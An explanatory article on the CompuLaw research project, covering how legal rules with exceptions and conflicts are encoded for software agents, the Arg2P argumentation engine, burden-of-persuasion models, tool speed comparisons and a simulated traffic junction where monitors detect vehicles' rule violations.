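# CompuLaw's research on legal norms and normative reasoning in AI agents

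## What did CompuLaw set out to build?

CompuLaw, short for Computable Law, was a research project on how to write legal rules in a form that computer programs can reason with, so that software takes account of the law while it runs. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, supported it with Advanced Grant 833647. The principal investigator was Giovanni Sartor, a legal philosopher and past president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. The University of Bologna hosted the project and contributed expertise in logic, legal informatics and computer science, while the European University Institute (EUI), near Florence, contributed expertise in law, economics and the theory of regulation. The budget was €2,273,550, of which €1,274,200 went to the EUI, according to early EU figures in Opendata, web and dolomites' *Computable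 Law*.

The project ran from 1 November 2019 to 31 October 2025. The end date comes from the Bologna group's page for *Arg-tuProlog*, a tool for reasoning about which country's law applies to a case. Sartor's biography in CompuLaw's *Board* gives 31 October 2024, the end of the original five-year term, but it evidently predates the extra year. The later date fits the final conference, held at the EUI on 14–15 July 2025, which the organisers described in EUI's *CompuLaw Final Conference* (2025) as the conclusion of six years of research.

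### The argument for computable law

Sartor (2020) gave the reasoning behind the project in *Overview*, a talk at the kick-off meeting in Bologna on 27 January 2020. He argued that people need to watch over computations and foresee when they will do something unlawful, but cannot do this in real time because programs act too fast, there are too many of them, and they interact in too many ways. He held that building hard limits into each system beforehand also fails, because the systems are complex, they adapt, and people deploy them in settings too varied for a designer to cover. He concluded that law must become an internal component of the computation, so that the system itself works out, as it runs, what the law requires of it.

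The team repeated the argument in *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, its official report for November 2022 to April 2024 on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. There the team contrasted the internal component with law as "only an external constraint". The word "only" matters because courts and fines were to stay. The grant's original objective, given in CORDIS's *Legal protection in the era of infosphere*, was the slightly milder one of making law "computation-oriented".

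The argument depends most on its last step, which does not follow from the others alone. Other programs could monitor AI systems, or a system could learn lawful behaviour from examples without containing any written rules. CompuLaw itself wanted citizens and civil society to use AI systems to check other AI systems, and it planned to study how software can learn compliance from past cases. Written rules add a reason that a person can inspect, because a system that used a rule to reach its decision can cite that rule. Sartor wanted systems to justify their conduct in this way and to call for human help when they need it and can get it.

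He distinguished two ways of building compliance into a system. In implicit law-by-design, engineers make illegal behaviour harder, for instance through security measures, but the system does not represent the law. In explicit law-by-design, the system represents the law and acts on that representation. CompuLaw pursued the explicit kind and called the software an artificial legal agent, or ALA (some project documents use "autonomous legal agent"). An ALA applies the law to its own behaviour and to that of others, and Sartor wanted it to be both able and motivated to comply.

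He left many questions open at the start. Among other things, he asked the meeting which legal requirements to make computable and to what extent, how to handle conflicts between norms, and how to apply rules in light of legal values. Even the thesis describes norms as "partially translated" into computable form, and that qualification is relevant to the later dispute with critics of computable law.

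### The basic concepts in one example

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligations, prohibitions and permissions. For example, under EU consumer law, a person who orders shoes from a web shop may cancel within fourteen days of delivery, and the shop must then refund the price. The customer has a permission to cancel, since neither cancelling nor keeping the shoes breaks a rule. The shop has an obligation to refund the price if the customer cancels.

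The right to cancel has exceptions, such as one for goods made to the customer's specifications. The rule behind it is therefore defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger contrary rule defeats it. Lawyers routinely apply such rules without first checking every conceivable exception, and wait for someone to raise one.

An argument is a chain of such rules that starts from facts. The customer argues that the order was online and the cancellation came on the tenth day, so the right to cancel applies and the shop must refund. The shop replies that it cut the shoes to measurements the customer had sent, so the exception applies and there is no right to cancel. The shop's argument defeats the customer's because the exception has priority over the general rule. If the "measurements" turn out to be an ordinary shoe size, the shop's argument fails and the customer's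 succeeds again.

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it to pursue a goal, without a person directing each step. The shop might use one to handle returns. The agent would read the cancellation and either pay the refund or refuse it. An artificial legal agent doing the same job would work through the arguments above before acting, and could show the customer the rule it relied on.

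### A statute as a program

CompuLaw drew on two bodies of research, one on AI and law and the other on systems of interacting agents. The best-known early work on statutes as programs comes from Imperial College London. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, put it first among the projects to represent legislation in logic. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of the 1981 Act, which defines who is a British citizen, into rules for the programming language Prolog. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. The rule for the Act's first subsection runs roughly as follows: a person x acquires citizenship on date y if

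- the United Kingdom is x's place of birth,
- y is x's date of birth,
- y falls on or after the day the Act took effect, and
- some parent of x is, on date y, a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion, trying to establish each condition in turn. It uses other rules where there are any and otherwise prompts the user for the fact. In a sample session, the user wanted to know whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program requested Peter's date and place of birth, then his father's details, and confirmed that Peter was a citizen on that date. On request, it printed the rules it had used.

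Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The group estimated that the whole Act would come to about 500 rules. By December, about 150 of them, on how people acquire citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The translation was done by trial and error. For example, a later section of the Act lets the parents' marriage make an illegitimate child legitimate. A man can therefore become a child's legal father years after the birth, so every rule that mentioned a parent had to be revised to include a date.

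The program handled exceptions with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. An exception therefore does not apply to a person unless the program can prove that it does. This works where the statute lists all the cases, and Sergot and colleagues found that it was adequate for most of the Act. It failed for abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot find a qualifying parent, so it treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The clause needs two kinds of "not", one for what nobody has proved and one for what somebody has disproved. The group worked around the problem by having the user supply the negative facts.

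The same clause shows why legal conclusions are provisional. If the parents are found later and neither qualifies, the conclusion that the child is a citizen must be withdrawn. The group noticed that the drafters had not provided for this case.

The program handles vague terms in the simplest possible way. Where the Act requires "good character", the program assumes it and returns a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This is acceptable when a human official reads the answer and supplies the missing judgement, but an agent that has to act on the answer has no official to do that.

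Sergot and colleagues chose the Act because it was largely self-contained and, in 1983, free of case law. They stressed that they had not taken on the harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, classes the program as a proof of concept in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022). The program lacked two things that CompuLaw needed. It sorts people into categories and has no duties of its own to keep or break. It also cannot weigh one rule against another, because the programmer has already written each exception into the rule that it limits.

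### Arguments about which rule prevails

In 1997, Henry Prakken and Sartor addressed the weighing of rules in *Argument-based extended logic programming with defeasible priorities*. Their system uses Prolog-style rules but has both kinds of "not". The weak kind holds as long as nothing shows otherwise, while the explicit kind needs its own support. This distinction was needed for the clause on abandoned babies.

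A general rule and its exception can now be written as separate rules. When they support arguments for contradictory conclusions, priorities between the rules determine which argument defeats the other. Prakken and Sartor's new idea, named in the title, was to treat each priority as a conclusion that somebody has to argue for and somebody else can attack, instead of fixing the priorities in advance. Lawyers routinely argue about priorities in this way. One side relies on the principle that a later statute prevails over an earlier one, the other replies that the earlier statute ranks higher, and they then argue over which of these two principles governs.

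A proof in the system is a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent makes an argument, the opponent attacks it with a counterargument, and the proponent has to answer. The argument is justified if the proponent can leave the opponent without a move, whichever attacks the opponent chooses. CompuLaw's own argumentation engine, Arg2P, belongs to the same line of work. The system determines which conclusions the rules support, but not what a machine should do with them.

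### Norms for agents

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, already had agents that act. They turned to norms because they needed a way to keep order among agents that nobody controls centrally. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, defined the new area as the intersection of normative systems and multi-agent systems. They argued by analogy that because norms are a key element of human social intelligence, artificial agents that work with people may need them too.

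*Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (2008), by the same three researchers, gives a fuller definition that a workshop in the field agreed on after four days of discussion. Under this definition, a normative multi-agent system has mechanisms to represent, communicate, deliberate about, modify and enforce norms, and to "detect norm violation and fulfilment", among other things. Detecting violations is useful only if agents can commit them, so a norm in this sense differs from a hard limit in the code, which leaves an agent nothing to decide. Sartor's demand that an ALA be motivated to comply makes sense only if norms are something the agent can violate.

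CompuLaw's *Project Articulation*, an outline of its work, describes how the team planned to join the two bodies of research. The ALAs would follow the belief-desire-intention model, a standard design in which an agent has beliefs about the world and desires for how it should be, and commits to some of those desires as intentions. CompuLaw would add norms, legitimacy and trust to the model, and supply the norms as defeasible rules open to argument. Sartor told the kick-off meeting that there was still no comprehensive framework drawing on both legal theory and computer science, and the project was to provide one.

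### The plan and the people

The work fell into three subprojects:

- Subproject 1, under Francesca Lagioia, dealt with the legal issues: how computations affect rights and interests, and who answers for the harm. Its case studies were autonomous transport and e-commerce.
- Subproject 2, under Roberta Calegari, covered the logic, the computing methods and the building of ALAs.
- Subproject 3, under Giuseppe Contissa, was to merge law and technology into one framework, with methods for translating legal requirements into computable norms and for checking that the translation is correct.

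In *Overview of Subproject 2*, Calegari (2020) laid out her part of the project year by year. The plan began with surveys of formal methods for the legal governance of computations, of existing artificial legal agents (ALAs), and of machine learning for the same purposes. The next steps were to develop a method for designing computable law and ALAs, build working software up to a "stable prototype", and validate the work by interviewing experts. Interviews can show whether lawyers and engineers find a design sensible, but not how often an agent complies with the law, and the plan listed no trial to measure that. By January 2020, the group had already published a comparison of logics for defeasible reasoning and started on Arg2P.

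Calegari developed the argumentation work with Andrea Omicini, a Bologna computer scientist who specialises in multi-agent systems, and Giuseppe Pisano, who joined the project as a doctoral student. Prakken took a part-time post at the EUI in 2021 and wrote with Calegari, Pisano and Sartor. Antonino Rotolo worked with Sartor on argumentation and explanation in law. Guido Governatori, a specialist in defeasible deontic logic, worked with Calegari and Pisano to compare technologies for checking compliance.

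Several of the outside collaborators were logicians. Agata Ciabattoni of the Vienna University of Technology contributed expertise in proof theory, and Juliano Maranhão wrote with Sartor on normative systems. Emiliano Lorini, who builds formal models of how agents think and interact, worked with Sartor and Andrea Loreggia, who had earlier studied how to embed ethical principles in AI systems. Galileo Sartor turned legal rules into logic programs. His co-authors in the CORDIS publication list include Adam Wyner, a researcher in AI and law, and Robert Kowalski, who helped create the British Nationality Act program. Kowalski later developed Logical English, a restricted form of English that translates directly into logic-programming rules, and the project used it as a notation that lawyers can read.

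The team also further developed Claudette, an existing system that detects unfair clauses in online contracts, to fit the project's goals. Claudette is not an agent that reasons about its own duties. The team planned to build such agents for autonomous vehicles and consumer markets, the two domains that match the case studies. Under the original schedule, subproject 2 should have been complete by April 2024, but the team's report for the period to that month still said that "prototype autonomous legal agents will be implemented" in both domains.

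## How can a program reason with legal rules that conflict and have exceptions?

Arg2P, CompuLaw's argumentation engine, treats a legal question as a dispute. It builds the arguments that the rules and facts allow, works out which ones defeat others, and reports those that survive. *Arg2P* (Calegari, Omicini and colleagues, 2022) describes the engine and its logic, which follows ASPIC+, a general framework for building arguments from rules, and adds obligations and burdens of proof.

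### From rules to surviving arguments

Arg2P has two kinds of rule. A strict rule, written p → q, has no exceptions, so if p is beyond dispute then q is too. A defeasible rule, written p ⇒ q, can have exceptions. Facts are likewise either axioms, which nobody can attack, or ordinary premises, which the other side can contradict. A superiority relation, written s ≻ r, means that rule s prevails over rule r.

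The dispute over the made-to-measure shoes needs five defeasible rules and one priority, with ¬ for "not" and O for "it is obligatory that":

- r1: online order, cancelled in time ⇒ right to cancel
- r2: made to specification ⇒ ¬right to cancel
- r3: right to cancel, cancelled in time ⇒ O(refund)
- r4: customer sent measurements ⇒ made to specification
- r5: measurements are an ordinary size ⇒ r4 does not apply
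- r2 ≻ r1

The engine chains these rules into arguments. The customer's argument for a refund uses r1 and then r3, so it contains a smaller argument for the right to cancel. Anything that defeats the smaller argument also defeats the larger one.

The shop replies with r4 and r2. This is a rebuttal, an argument for the opposite of a conclusion the other side reached by a defeasible rule. Because r2 ≻ r1, the shop's rebuttal succeeds and the customer's argument cannot rebut it in return. The customer can still undercut the shop's argument with r5. An undercutting argument attacks the step from a rule's conditions to its conclusion. Under r5, the measurements are no reason to think the shop made the shoes specially, though it may still have done so. The customer could also undermine the shop's argument by contradicting one of its ordinary premises, for instance with evidence that they never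 sent any measurements.

The user chooses which rules the engine compares, and this choice matters in longer chains. Under the last-link principle, the engine compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, while under the weakest-link principle it compares all the defeasible rules and premises.

The engine then labels each argument. An argument is IN if all its attackers are OUT, OUT if at least one attacker is IN, and UND (undecided) otherwise. Several labellings can satisfy these conditions, and the grounded labelling is the one that accepts the fewest arguments. To find it by hand, one marks every argument without attackers IN, marks everything those arguments attack OUT, and repeats until nothing changes, ignoring attackers already marked OUT. The remaining arguments are UND. If the customer has no evidence that the size was ordinary, nothing attacks the shop's argument, so it is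 IN and the argument for a refund is OUT. With that evidence, the undercutting argument is IN, the shop's argument is OUT, and the argument for a refund is IN.

Adding r5 doesn't change the other rules, which is an advantage over the British Nationality Act program. However, the 2022 engine takes the priorities as given, unlike Prakken and Sartor's 1997 system. *Argumentation for Legal Reasoning* (Pisano 2024), a doctoral thesis funded by CompuLaw, extended the framework so that arguments can also be about the rules, the conflicts and the preferences.

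### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Arg2P defines obligation, prohibition and permission with the single operator O. A prohibition of p is O(¬p), an obligation that p not happen. A permission of p is ¬O(¬p), the absence of an obligation to avoid p. For example, a permission to withhold the refund is ¬O(refund), which conflicts with O(refund). The engine treats such pairs as contradictory conclusions, so arguments about duties can rebut each other just as arguments about facts can.

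O(refund) and ¬refund do not conflict, because the shop can have a duty to refund and fail to do so. A logic that treated them as contradictory could not describe a violation.

### Who loses when the evidence is balanced

A judge has to decide a case even when the evidence is evenly balanced, but the grounded labelling may leave the answer undecided. The law deals with this through the burden of persuasion, under which the side that bears the burden loses the issue if it fails to convince the court. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) distinguishes this from the burden of production, which is the task of bringing evidence. In a murder trial, a defendant who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not in self-defence.

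Suppose that a driver has injured a pedestrian. One witness testifies that the driver was careful and another that the driver was not, and neither is more credible. The rules are:

- r1: first witness's testimony ⇒ careful
- r2: second witness's testimony ⇒ ¬careful
- r3: ¬careful, caused harm ⇒ liable

Argument A supports "careful", argument B supports "not careful", and argument C supports "liable". Without a burden, A and B rebut each other, and A also attacks C because C contains B. Each of the three has an attacker that is not OUT, so the grounded labelling leaves them all UND.

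The burden of persuasion changes when one argument can rebut another. An argument whose conclusion carries the burden must be superior to an opposing argument to rebut it, while an argument without the burden succeeds unless the opposing argument is superior.

If the burden is on "careful", A can no longer rebut B or C because it is no stronger than B, while B still rebuts A. Nothing defeats B or C, so both are IN, A is OUT, and the driver is liable. If the burden is on "not careful" instead, B can no longer rebut A, but A still rebuts B and therefore C. A is then IN, B and C are OUT, and no argument for liability remains.

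| Argument | No burden | Burden on "careful" | Burden on "not careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful | UND | OUT | IN |
| B: not careful | UND | IN | OUT |
| C: liable | UND | IN | OUT |

The burden of persuasion can also shift within one case. In Calegari and Sartor's example of medical malpractice, the patient has to persuade the court that the doctor is liable, but the doctor has to persuade it that she was not negligent. The model applies burdens to the smaller arguments first, so if the doctor fails to persuade the court, her negligence is established and she can no longer resist liability by claiming she was careful.

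This model uses the burden of proof only to choose between existing arguments. If neither witness had come forward, there would be no argument for "not careful", r3 would not apply, and a driver with the burden of proving care would escape liability by staying silent. The remedy is to rewrite the rules so that harm alone supports liability and care is an exception that takes priority. Calegari and Sartor wrote their malpractice rules this way. They left different standards of proof, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", to later work.

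The 2020 and 2022 definitions also disagree when the premises of the conflicting arguments are themselves disputed. Suppose witnesses contradict each other about the car's speed, and the rules infer care from low speed and carelessness from high speed. With the burden on "careful", both definitions reject the argument for care. Under the 2020 definition, the argument for carelessness then succeeds even though the speed remains uncertain, so the driver is liable. Under the 2022 definition, the testimony about low speed still attacks a premise of that argument, so carelessness and liability both stay undecided. Calegari and colleagues nevertheless reported that their engine finds an ambulance driver liable in a case like this. The engine applies burdens in a second stage, after the grounded labelling, as the 2020 model does, which would explain the result.

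### What the computation costs

In its graph mode, Arg2P derives every possible argument and then labels them all. Deriving them takes a lot of computation, because after each new step the engine has to search the whole rule base again for rules that could extend the argument. The amount of computation therefore grows with both the number of rules and the length of the arguments. Computing the grounded labelling takes only polynomial time.

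The query mode answers one question at a time, using an algorithm inspired by DeLP, an older argumentation system. It builds an argument for the claim, looks for attackers, and then examines the attackers of those attackers. An argument is OUT if any of its attackers is IN. If none is IN, the argument is UND when an attacker is itself UND or already appears earlier in the same chain, which makes the dispute circular. Otherwise, the argument is IN. To decide whether the shop must give a refund, the engine would evaluate the rules on cancellation but not those on guarantees or delivery.

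If every argument affects every other, the query mode saves no computation. It also supports only the grounded labelling, so the user must evaluate the full graph to answer a question that depends on the burden of persuasion. Pisano later worked on speeding up the evaluation by distributing it among parallel processes.

### Chains of obligations

Governatori, Rotolo and their co-authors work with defeasible logic, which derives conclusions from rules and priorities without building a graph of arguments. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) extends this logic with rules for obligations and rules for permissions, and shows that computing time grows only linearly with the size of the rule set.

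Their logic has a special operator for contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone violates another obligation. These have troubled logicians since 1963, when Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) restates. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. Jones does not go. From these four statements, standard deontic logic derives both that Jones ought to tell them and that he ought not to.

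Defeasible rules avoid the contradiction if a rule takes effect only when its condition is a fact. Jones has not gone, so only the rule against announcing his visit applies. The drawback is that the program cannot conclude, before Jones sets out, that he ought to announce his visit.

The operator, written ⊗, puts an obligation and its substitutes into one rule:

- invoice ⇒ O: pay within 30 days ⊗ pay interest

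When the customer receives the invoice, they have an obligation to pay within 30 days. If they miss the deadline, they have an obligation to pay interest. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) uses the same operator in a logic for legal rules written in a standard XML format.

Writing the same duties as two separate rules would change the result for a customer who pays late with interest. The customer would have broken one rule and kept the other, so the case as a whole would count as non-compliant. Under the chain, the customer has complied, though to a lower degree than by paying on time. Governatori and colleagues argued that the chain gives the legally correct result for such a contract.

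They used the same construction for an Australian statute that forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence, with a civil penalty of 2,000 units. It is less convincing there, because a lender who trades without a licence and pays the penalty would count as having complied to a lower degree, although the statute is meant to stop the trading. Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether a sanction repairs a violation or only punishes it.

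Governatori and colleagues also objected to defining permission as the absence of a prohibition, because this misses permissions that a legislator grants as exceptions. Suppose the law forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If the rule about the sign creates an obligation and overrides the prohibition, drivers who see the sign must turn. A rule that creates a permission removes the prohibition without obliging them to turn. Arg2P uses the definition they criticised but can still handle this case, because a rule can conclude ¬O(¬turn) and have priority over the prohibition.

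Defeasible deontic logic can express in one line that paying interest makes up for paying late, while Arg2P needs separate rules for the violation and its repair. However, Arg2P can state the burden of persuasion separately from the legal rules and display the whole dispute.

### Comparing the formalisms on one case

*Argumentation and Defeasible Reasoning in the Law* (Billi, Calegari and colleagues, 2021) extends the Bologna group's 2019 comparison of defeasible reasoning systems. It presents one malpractice case in five formalisms. John sues his doctor, Mary. His expert testifies that she harmed him, and her expert testifies that she followed the medical guidelines. One rule makes doctors liable for harm they cause, and another exempts doctors who followed the guidelines.

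In d-Prolog, an implementation of defeasible logic, the two rules cancelled each other out until the researchers gave priority to the exemption, which made Mary not liable. When John's expert also testified that she had not followed the guidelines, d-Prolog derived that she was liable. The experts' disagreement had cancelled the finding that she followed the guidelines, so the exemption no longer applied. Logicians call this ambiguity blocking, which means that when two conclusions conflict and neither prevails, the program uses neither in later reasoning. In Arg2P, conclusions that depend on an unresolved conflict are also unresolved, so the conflict over the guidelines leaves liability undecided.

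Ambiguity blocking amounts to a fixed burden of proof, since whoever relies on a disputed fact loses. In the driver's case, the injured pedestrian would lose, because the claim relies on "not careful" under r3. To put the burden on the driver, a programmer would have to rewrite the rules to make care an exception. Billi and colleagues accepted that ambiguity blocking suits disputed facts but found it unsuitable for conflicts between legal norms. Lawyers may also want to see what would follow if a doubtful point were decided either way. Arg2P can show this with its complete labellings, as Mary is liable in one and not in another.

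The other systems also had limits. Clingo, a solver for answer set programming (a kind of logic programming designed for hard search problems), returned no answer until the researchers wrote the exemption into the liability rule as an exception. The available program for ABA+, another argumentation framework, could not use variables, so a rule about doctors in general would need a separate copy for each doctor. Billi and colleagues concluded that a fast tool such as defeasible logic, answer set programming or plain Prolog may be best for applying legislation whose priorities are clear in advance. They preferred argumentation where users need to see the competing positions and why one prevailed.

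### How slow is Arg2P?

Governatori later worked with Calegari and Pisano on a comparison that measured the difference in speed. It used a software licence with three prohibitions, three permissions and two obligations, and four of these norms override others. For example, a licensee must not publish an evaluation of the product without approval, and a licensee who publishes one anyway must remove it. The researchers generated artificial cases by choosing at random which actions had taken place, and ran seven tools on an ordinary PC with 16 gigabytes of memory.

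| Tool | 10 cases (seconds) | 30 cases (seconds) | 50 cases (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clingo (answer set programming) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| DLV2 (answer set programming) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DLV (answer set programming with rule priorities) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SHACL (a web standard for checking data) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| SPINdle (defeasible logic) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| PROLEG (Prolog for legal reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
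| Arg2P | 398 | 1,040 | 1,927 |

Arg2P took 32 minutes to process 50 cases that DLV2 finished in less than a tenth of a second. The researchers attributed this to building the argument graph and left Arg2P out of the larger tests. The timings are therefore weak evidence of how its query mode performs. They also favour some of the other tools, because they exclude the time needed to convert data into each tool's format. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) points out that few of these reasoners can read RDF, a common format for data on the web, directly, and that conversion takes too long for very large datasets.

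Arg2P and PROLEG, the two slowest tools on these cases, were also the only ones that explained their conclusions. The researchers found explicit priorities easier to write than exceptions built from negation as failure, and PROLEG's developers had already moved away from negation as failure after feedback from lawyers and law students. To detect violations, Arg2P needed a separate rule for each obligation or prohibition, while answer set programming needed only one rule for all obligations and one for all prohibitions.

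None of the seven tools had a built-in way to handle the duty to remove a publication, so the researchers had to add rules by hand. Two other systems implement the ⊗ operator, but their source code is not public.

### A surviving argument as an explanation

The graph that makes Arg2P slow also contains the reasons for its answer. In *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, Rotolo and Sartor (2023) proposed that an explanation of a legal conclusion is a set of arguments that supports it but would not if any were removed. For the driver who had to prove care, the set contains the arguments for harm, carelessness and liability. A full account would add that the evidence was balanced and that the driver had the burden of proof, because without that burden the answer would be "undecided".

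They also defined contrastive explanations, which identify the smallest change in the facts or norms that would have prevented the conclusion. If the second witness had not testified, there would have been no argument for carelessness, and the driver would not have been liable under r3. Such an explanation can show the losing side which evidence or rule to challenge.

Rotolo and Sartor distinguished explaining a decision from justifying it. A person who justifies a decision endorses the reasons for it, while a person who explains it may only reconstruct the reasons of those who made it. An opponent of a judgment can therefore explain it fairly and still reject it. Both differ from describing how the judge reached the decision, which may have involved intuition or prejudice that never appears in the written reasons.

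A system that reasons with rules can show the inferences that produced its answer. An opaque machine-learning system does not use a legal argument to compute its answer, so someone has to construct one separately. That argument may be legally sound without describing why the system gave its answer.

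## How do agents use those rules when they act?

An agent that can work out what the law requires may still break it, so its designer has to decide whether to allow violations. The designer can make them impossible, for instance by having a car's controller cut the throttle whenever the light is red, in which case the car obeys the rule without representing it. Alternatively, the designer can let the agent reason about norms, leave it able to break them, and have other parts of the system detect and respond to violations.

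Calegari, Omicini and Sartor chose the second option in *Computable Law as Argumentation-based MAS* (multi-agent system), which they presented at a workshop in Bologna in September 2020. The paper sets out a vision and includes no working system. Its agents have "normative autonomy", meaning that they can violate a norm to achieve a goal or change the goal to fit the norm.

The researchers wanted to give cars explicit norms mainly because breaking a norm is sometimes right. They wanted cars to comply unless something more important intervenes, such as the need to save a passenger or pedestrian. A designer could write such exceptions into the throttle control but would have to foresee them all, and Sartor had argued at the kick-off meeting that designers cannot do this. The researchers also expected explicit norms to make violations easier to observe and the system's decisions easier to explain.

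Their list of ways to enforce norms still includes blocking specific actions, along with discouraging actions and using sanctions and rewards. They also wanted cars to follow some safety rules automatically, such as slowing down near a school. The design therefore combines blocking with the agent's own judgement, but they left open which norms to handle in each way.

In one scenario, a passenger tells a self-driving car, "bring me to the hospital". The car plans a route based on traffic laws, local policies and usual traffic conditions, and revises it if it encounters a crash or a protest. On the way, it exchanges arguments with other cars and with electronic institutions, which are software counterparts of real institutions. The electronic institutions provide the rules of a place and monitor for violations. The car does not need to store every local rule, because devices along the road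 can do some of the reasoning for it.

Calegari and colleagues acknowledged a difficulty with this plan. Argumentation systems usually assume either that the parties agree on what they know or that an external judge controls the dispute. Cars that meet by chance may not share the same information, and a single judge for all of them would be a bottleneck. The researchers suggested several judges, each responsible for a small area, or agreements that last for only one conversation. In their 2022 paper on Arg2P, they wrote that the best solution still had to be designed and tested.

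### A car and an ambulance at a red light

In *Mind the Gaps*, Galileo Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) built a small simulation in which vehicles can break traffic rules and other agents catch them. They wanted one set of rules that people can read and autonomous vehicles can execute, so that human drivers would find the vehicles predictable. They began with rules 170 to 183 of the UK Highway Code, which cover junctions.

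The rules are written in Logical English and kept as close as possible to the original text. Rule 171, for example, requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. In the simulation, this becomes a rule about a vehicle whose goal is to enter the junction. The vehicle stops when it approaches the sign, then queries the rules to find out whether it "can" enter, where "can" means "has permission to". Software translates the Logical English into Prolog, which computes the answer. The software can also translate the answer, and the steps that led to it, back into English.

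The Highway Code is not a statute, but its "MUST" and "MUST NOT" rules restate legal duties, and a driver who breaks one commits an offence. Most of the other rules describe how a good driver behaves, in terms such as "take extra care". Galileo Sartor and colleagues noted that a machine may need additional common-sense rules to apply these.

The vehicles move in NetLogo, a platform for simulating many agents at once. The simulation has three roads and two intersections, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. NetLogo contains only physical limits, such as preventing two vehicles from occupying the same space, while Prolog contains the legal rules. If the researchers switch Prolog off, the vehicles still drive and avoid each other, but they ignore the law. Some cars represent human drivers, who react with delays and may exceed the speed limit.

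Suppose that a car and an ambulance both drive through a red light. The simulation handles them as follows:

1. **Permission.** Each vehicle has the goal of entering the junction. Under the rules, the car has no permission to enter. The ambulance may pass the red light as long as this does not directly cause an accident, so it checks whether another vehicle is too close.
2. **Action.** The ambulance enters with permission. The car enters without it, as a human driver might.
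3. **Monitoring.** A monitor, which stands in for a camera or the police, observes the colour of the light and whether each vehicle is moving. Under its rule, a vehicle "potentially violates entering the junction" if it has a red light and has not stopped. The monitor therefore records a potential violation for both vehicles.
4. **Validation.** A validator applies the traffic rules again to determine what each vehicle could lawfully have done. The car could not lawfully enter, so its violation is punishable. The ambulance could, so its violation is "mitigated".
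5. **Penalty.** A punishable violation leads to a penalty. For failing to comply with a traffic sign, the researchers give £100 and three penalty points. The ambulance has no penalty to pay.

This division of labour lets the monitor work using only what a camera can record, without information about why the ambulance was in a hurry or which exemptions exist.

The validator's rule for "mitigated" violations tests only for permission, although the word suggests that excuses count too. Galileo Sartor and colleagues gave the example of a driver who is caught speeding but avoids the penalty by explaining that there was a medical emergency. If the traffic rules don't permit that driver to speed, the validator will classify the violation as punishable. A programmer could add the permission, but vehicles consult the same rules before they act, so they would treat an excuse that a court might accept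 afterwards as permission to speed.

Because driving and judging use the same rules, an autonomous car that always follows them cannot commit a punishable violation, provided that the validator works from the same facts as the car. But if the programmer has mistranslated a rule, the car may break the actual law and the validator will not flag the violation, so someone still has to compare the translation with the law.

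The researchers also assumed that the vehicles' sensors are always correct. A real car may misread the colour of a traffic light or fail to detect a stop sign, and it can then break the law even if its legal reasoning is correct. The published evidence consists of worked examples. The researchers did not report how many violations the rules prevented, how often the monitors missed one, or how the results changed when they switched the legal rules off.

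The simulation leaves open who should pay when an autonomous car violates a rule. Human drivers can weigh the time they would save against the fine and the chance of being caught. A driverless car has nobody on board to make that choice, so its designers must decide in advance when it may break a rule. Galileo Sartor and colleagues argued that when the system does all the driving, manufacturers and programmers bear most of the liability. They would be liable if a defect helped cause the accident, or if the car drove less safely than a careful human would have in the same conditions.

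### An ambulance accident in Arg2P

*Mind the Gaps* says little about how to resolve conflicts between rules. Calegari and colleagues had used a similar junction to show how Arg2P does this. Their first example has five defeasible rules and two priorities, here slightly simplified:

- r1: red light ⇒ O(stop)
- r2: green light ⇒ permission not to stop
- r3: authorised vehicle, siren on, emergency lights on ⇒ emergency
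- r4: emergency, red light ⇒ permission not to stop
- r5: another vehicle's emergency, green light ⇒ O(stop)
- r4 ≻ r1 and r5 ≻ r2

A car and an ambulance face a red light, while a pedestrian has a green one. The ambulance has its siren and emergency lights on. From these facts and the rules, the engine builds 15 arguments and labels them. It concludes that the car must stop, the ambulance may proceed, and the pedestrian must stop despite the green light. If the siren were off, the engine could not establish an emergency, so the ambulance would have to stop and the pedestrian could cross.

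These rules don't account for where road users are. Under r5, a pedestrian must stop for any ambulance in an emergency, even one that has already passed. If two ambulances in an emergency both had a green light, each would have to stop for the other, but if both had a red light, both could proceed. Calegari and colleagues offered the rules as an illustration, not a full treatment of traffic law, but the omission suggests that a usable version would need much more detail.

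In the second example, the pedestrian, Pino, crosses anyway, and an ambulance driven by Lisa hits him. The engine must now determine who is responsible. The researchers assumed that Italian law applies and modelled it as requiring both Pino and Lisa to prove that they were careful. Pino had a duty to stop and ignored it, so the engine finds him responsible. Lisa had permission to pass the red light, but two witnesses disagree about her speed. Because she has the burden of persuasion, the engine finds her responsible too.

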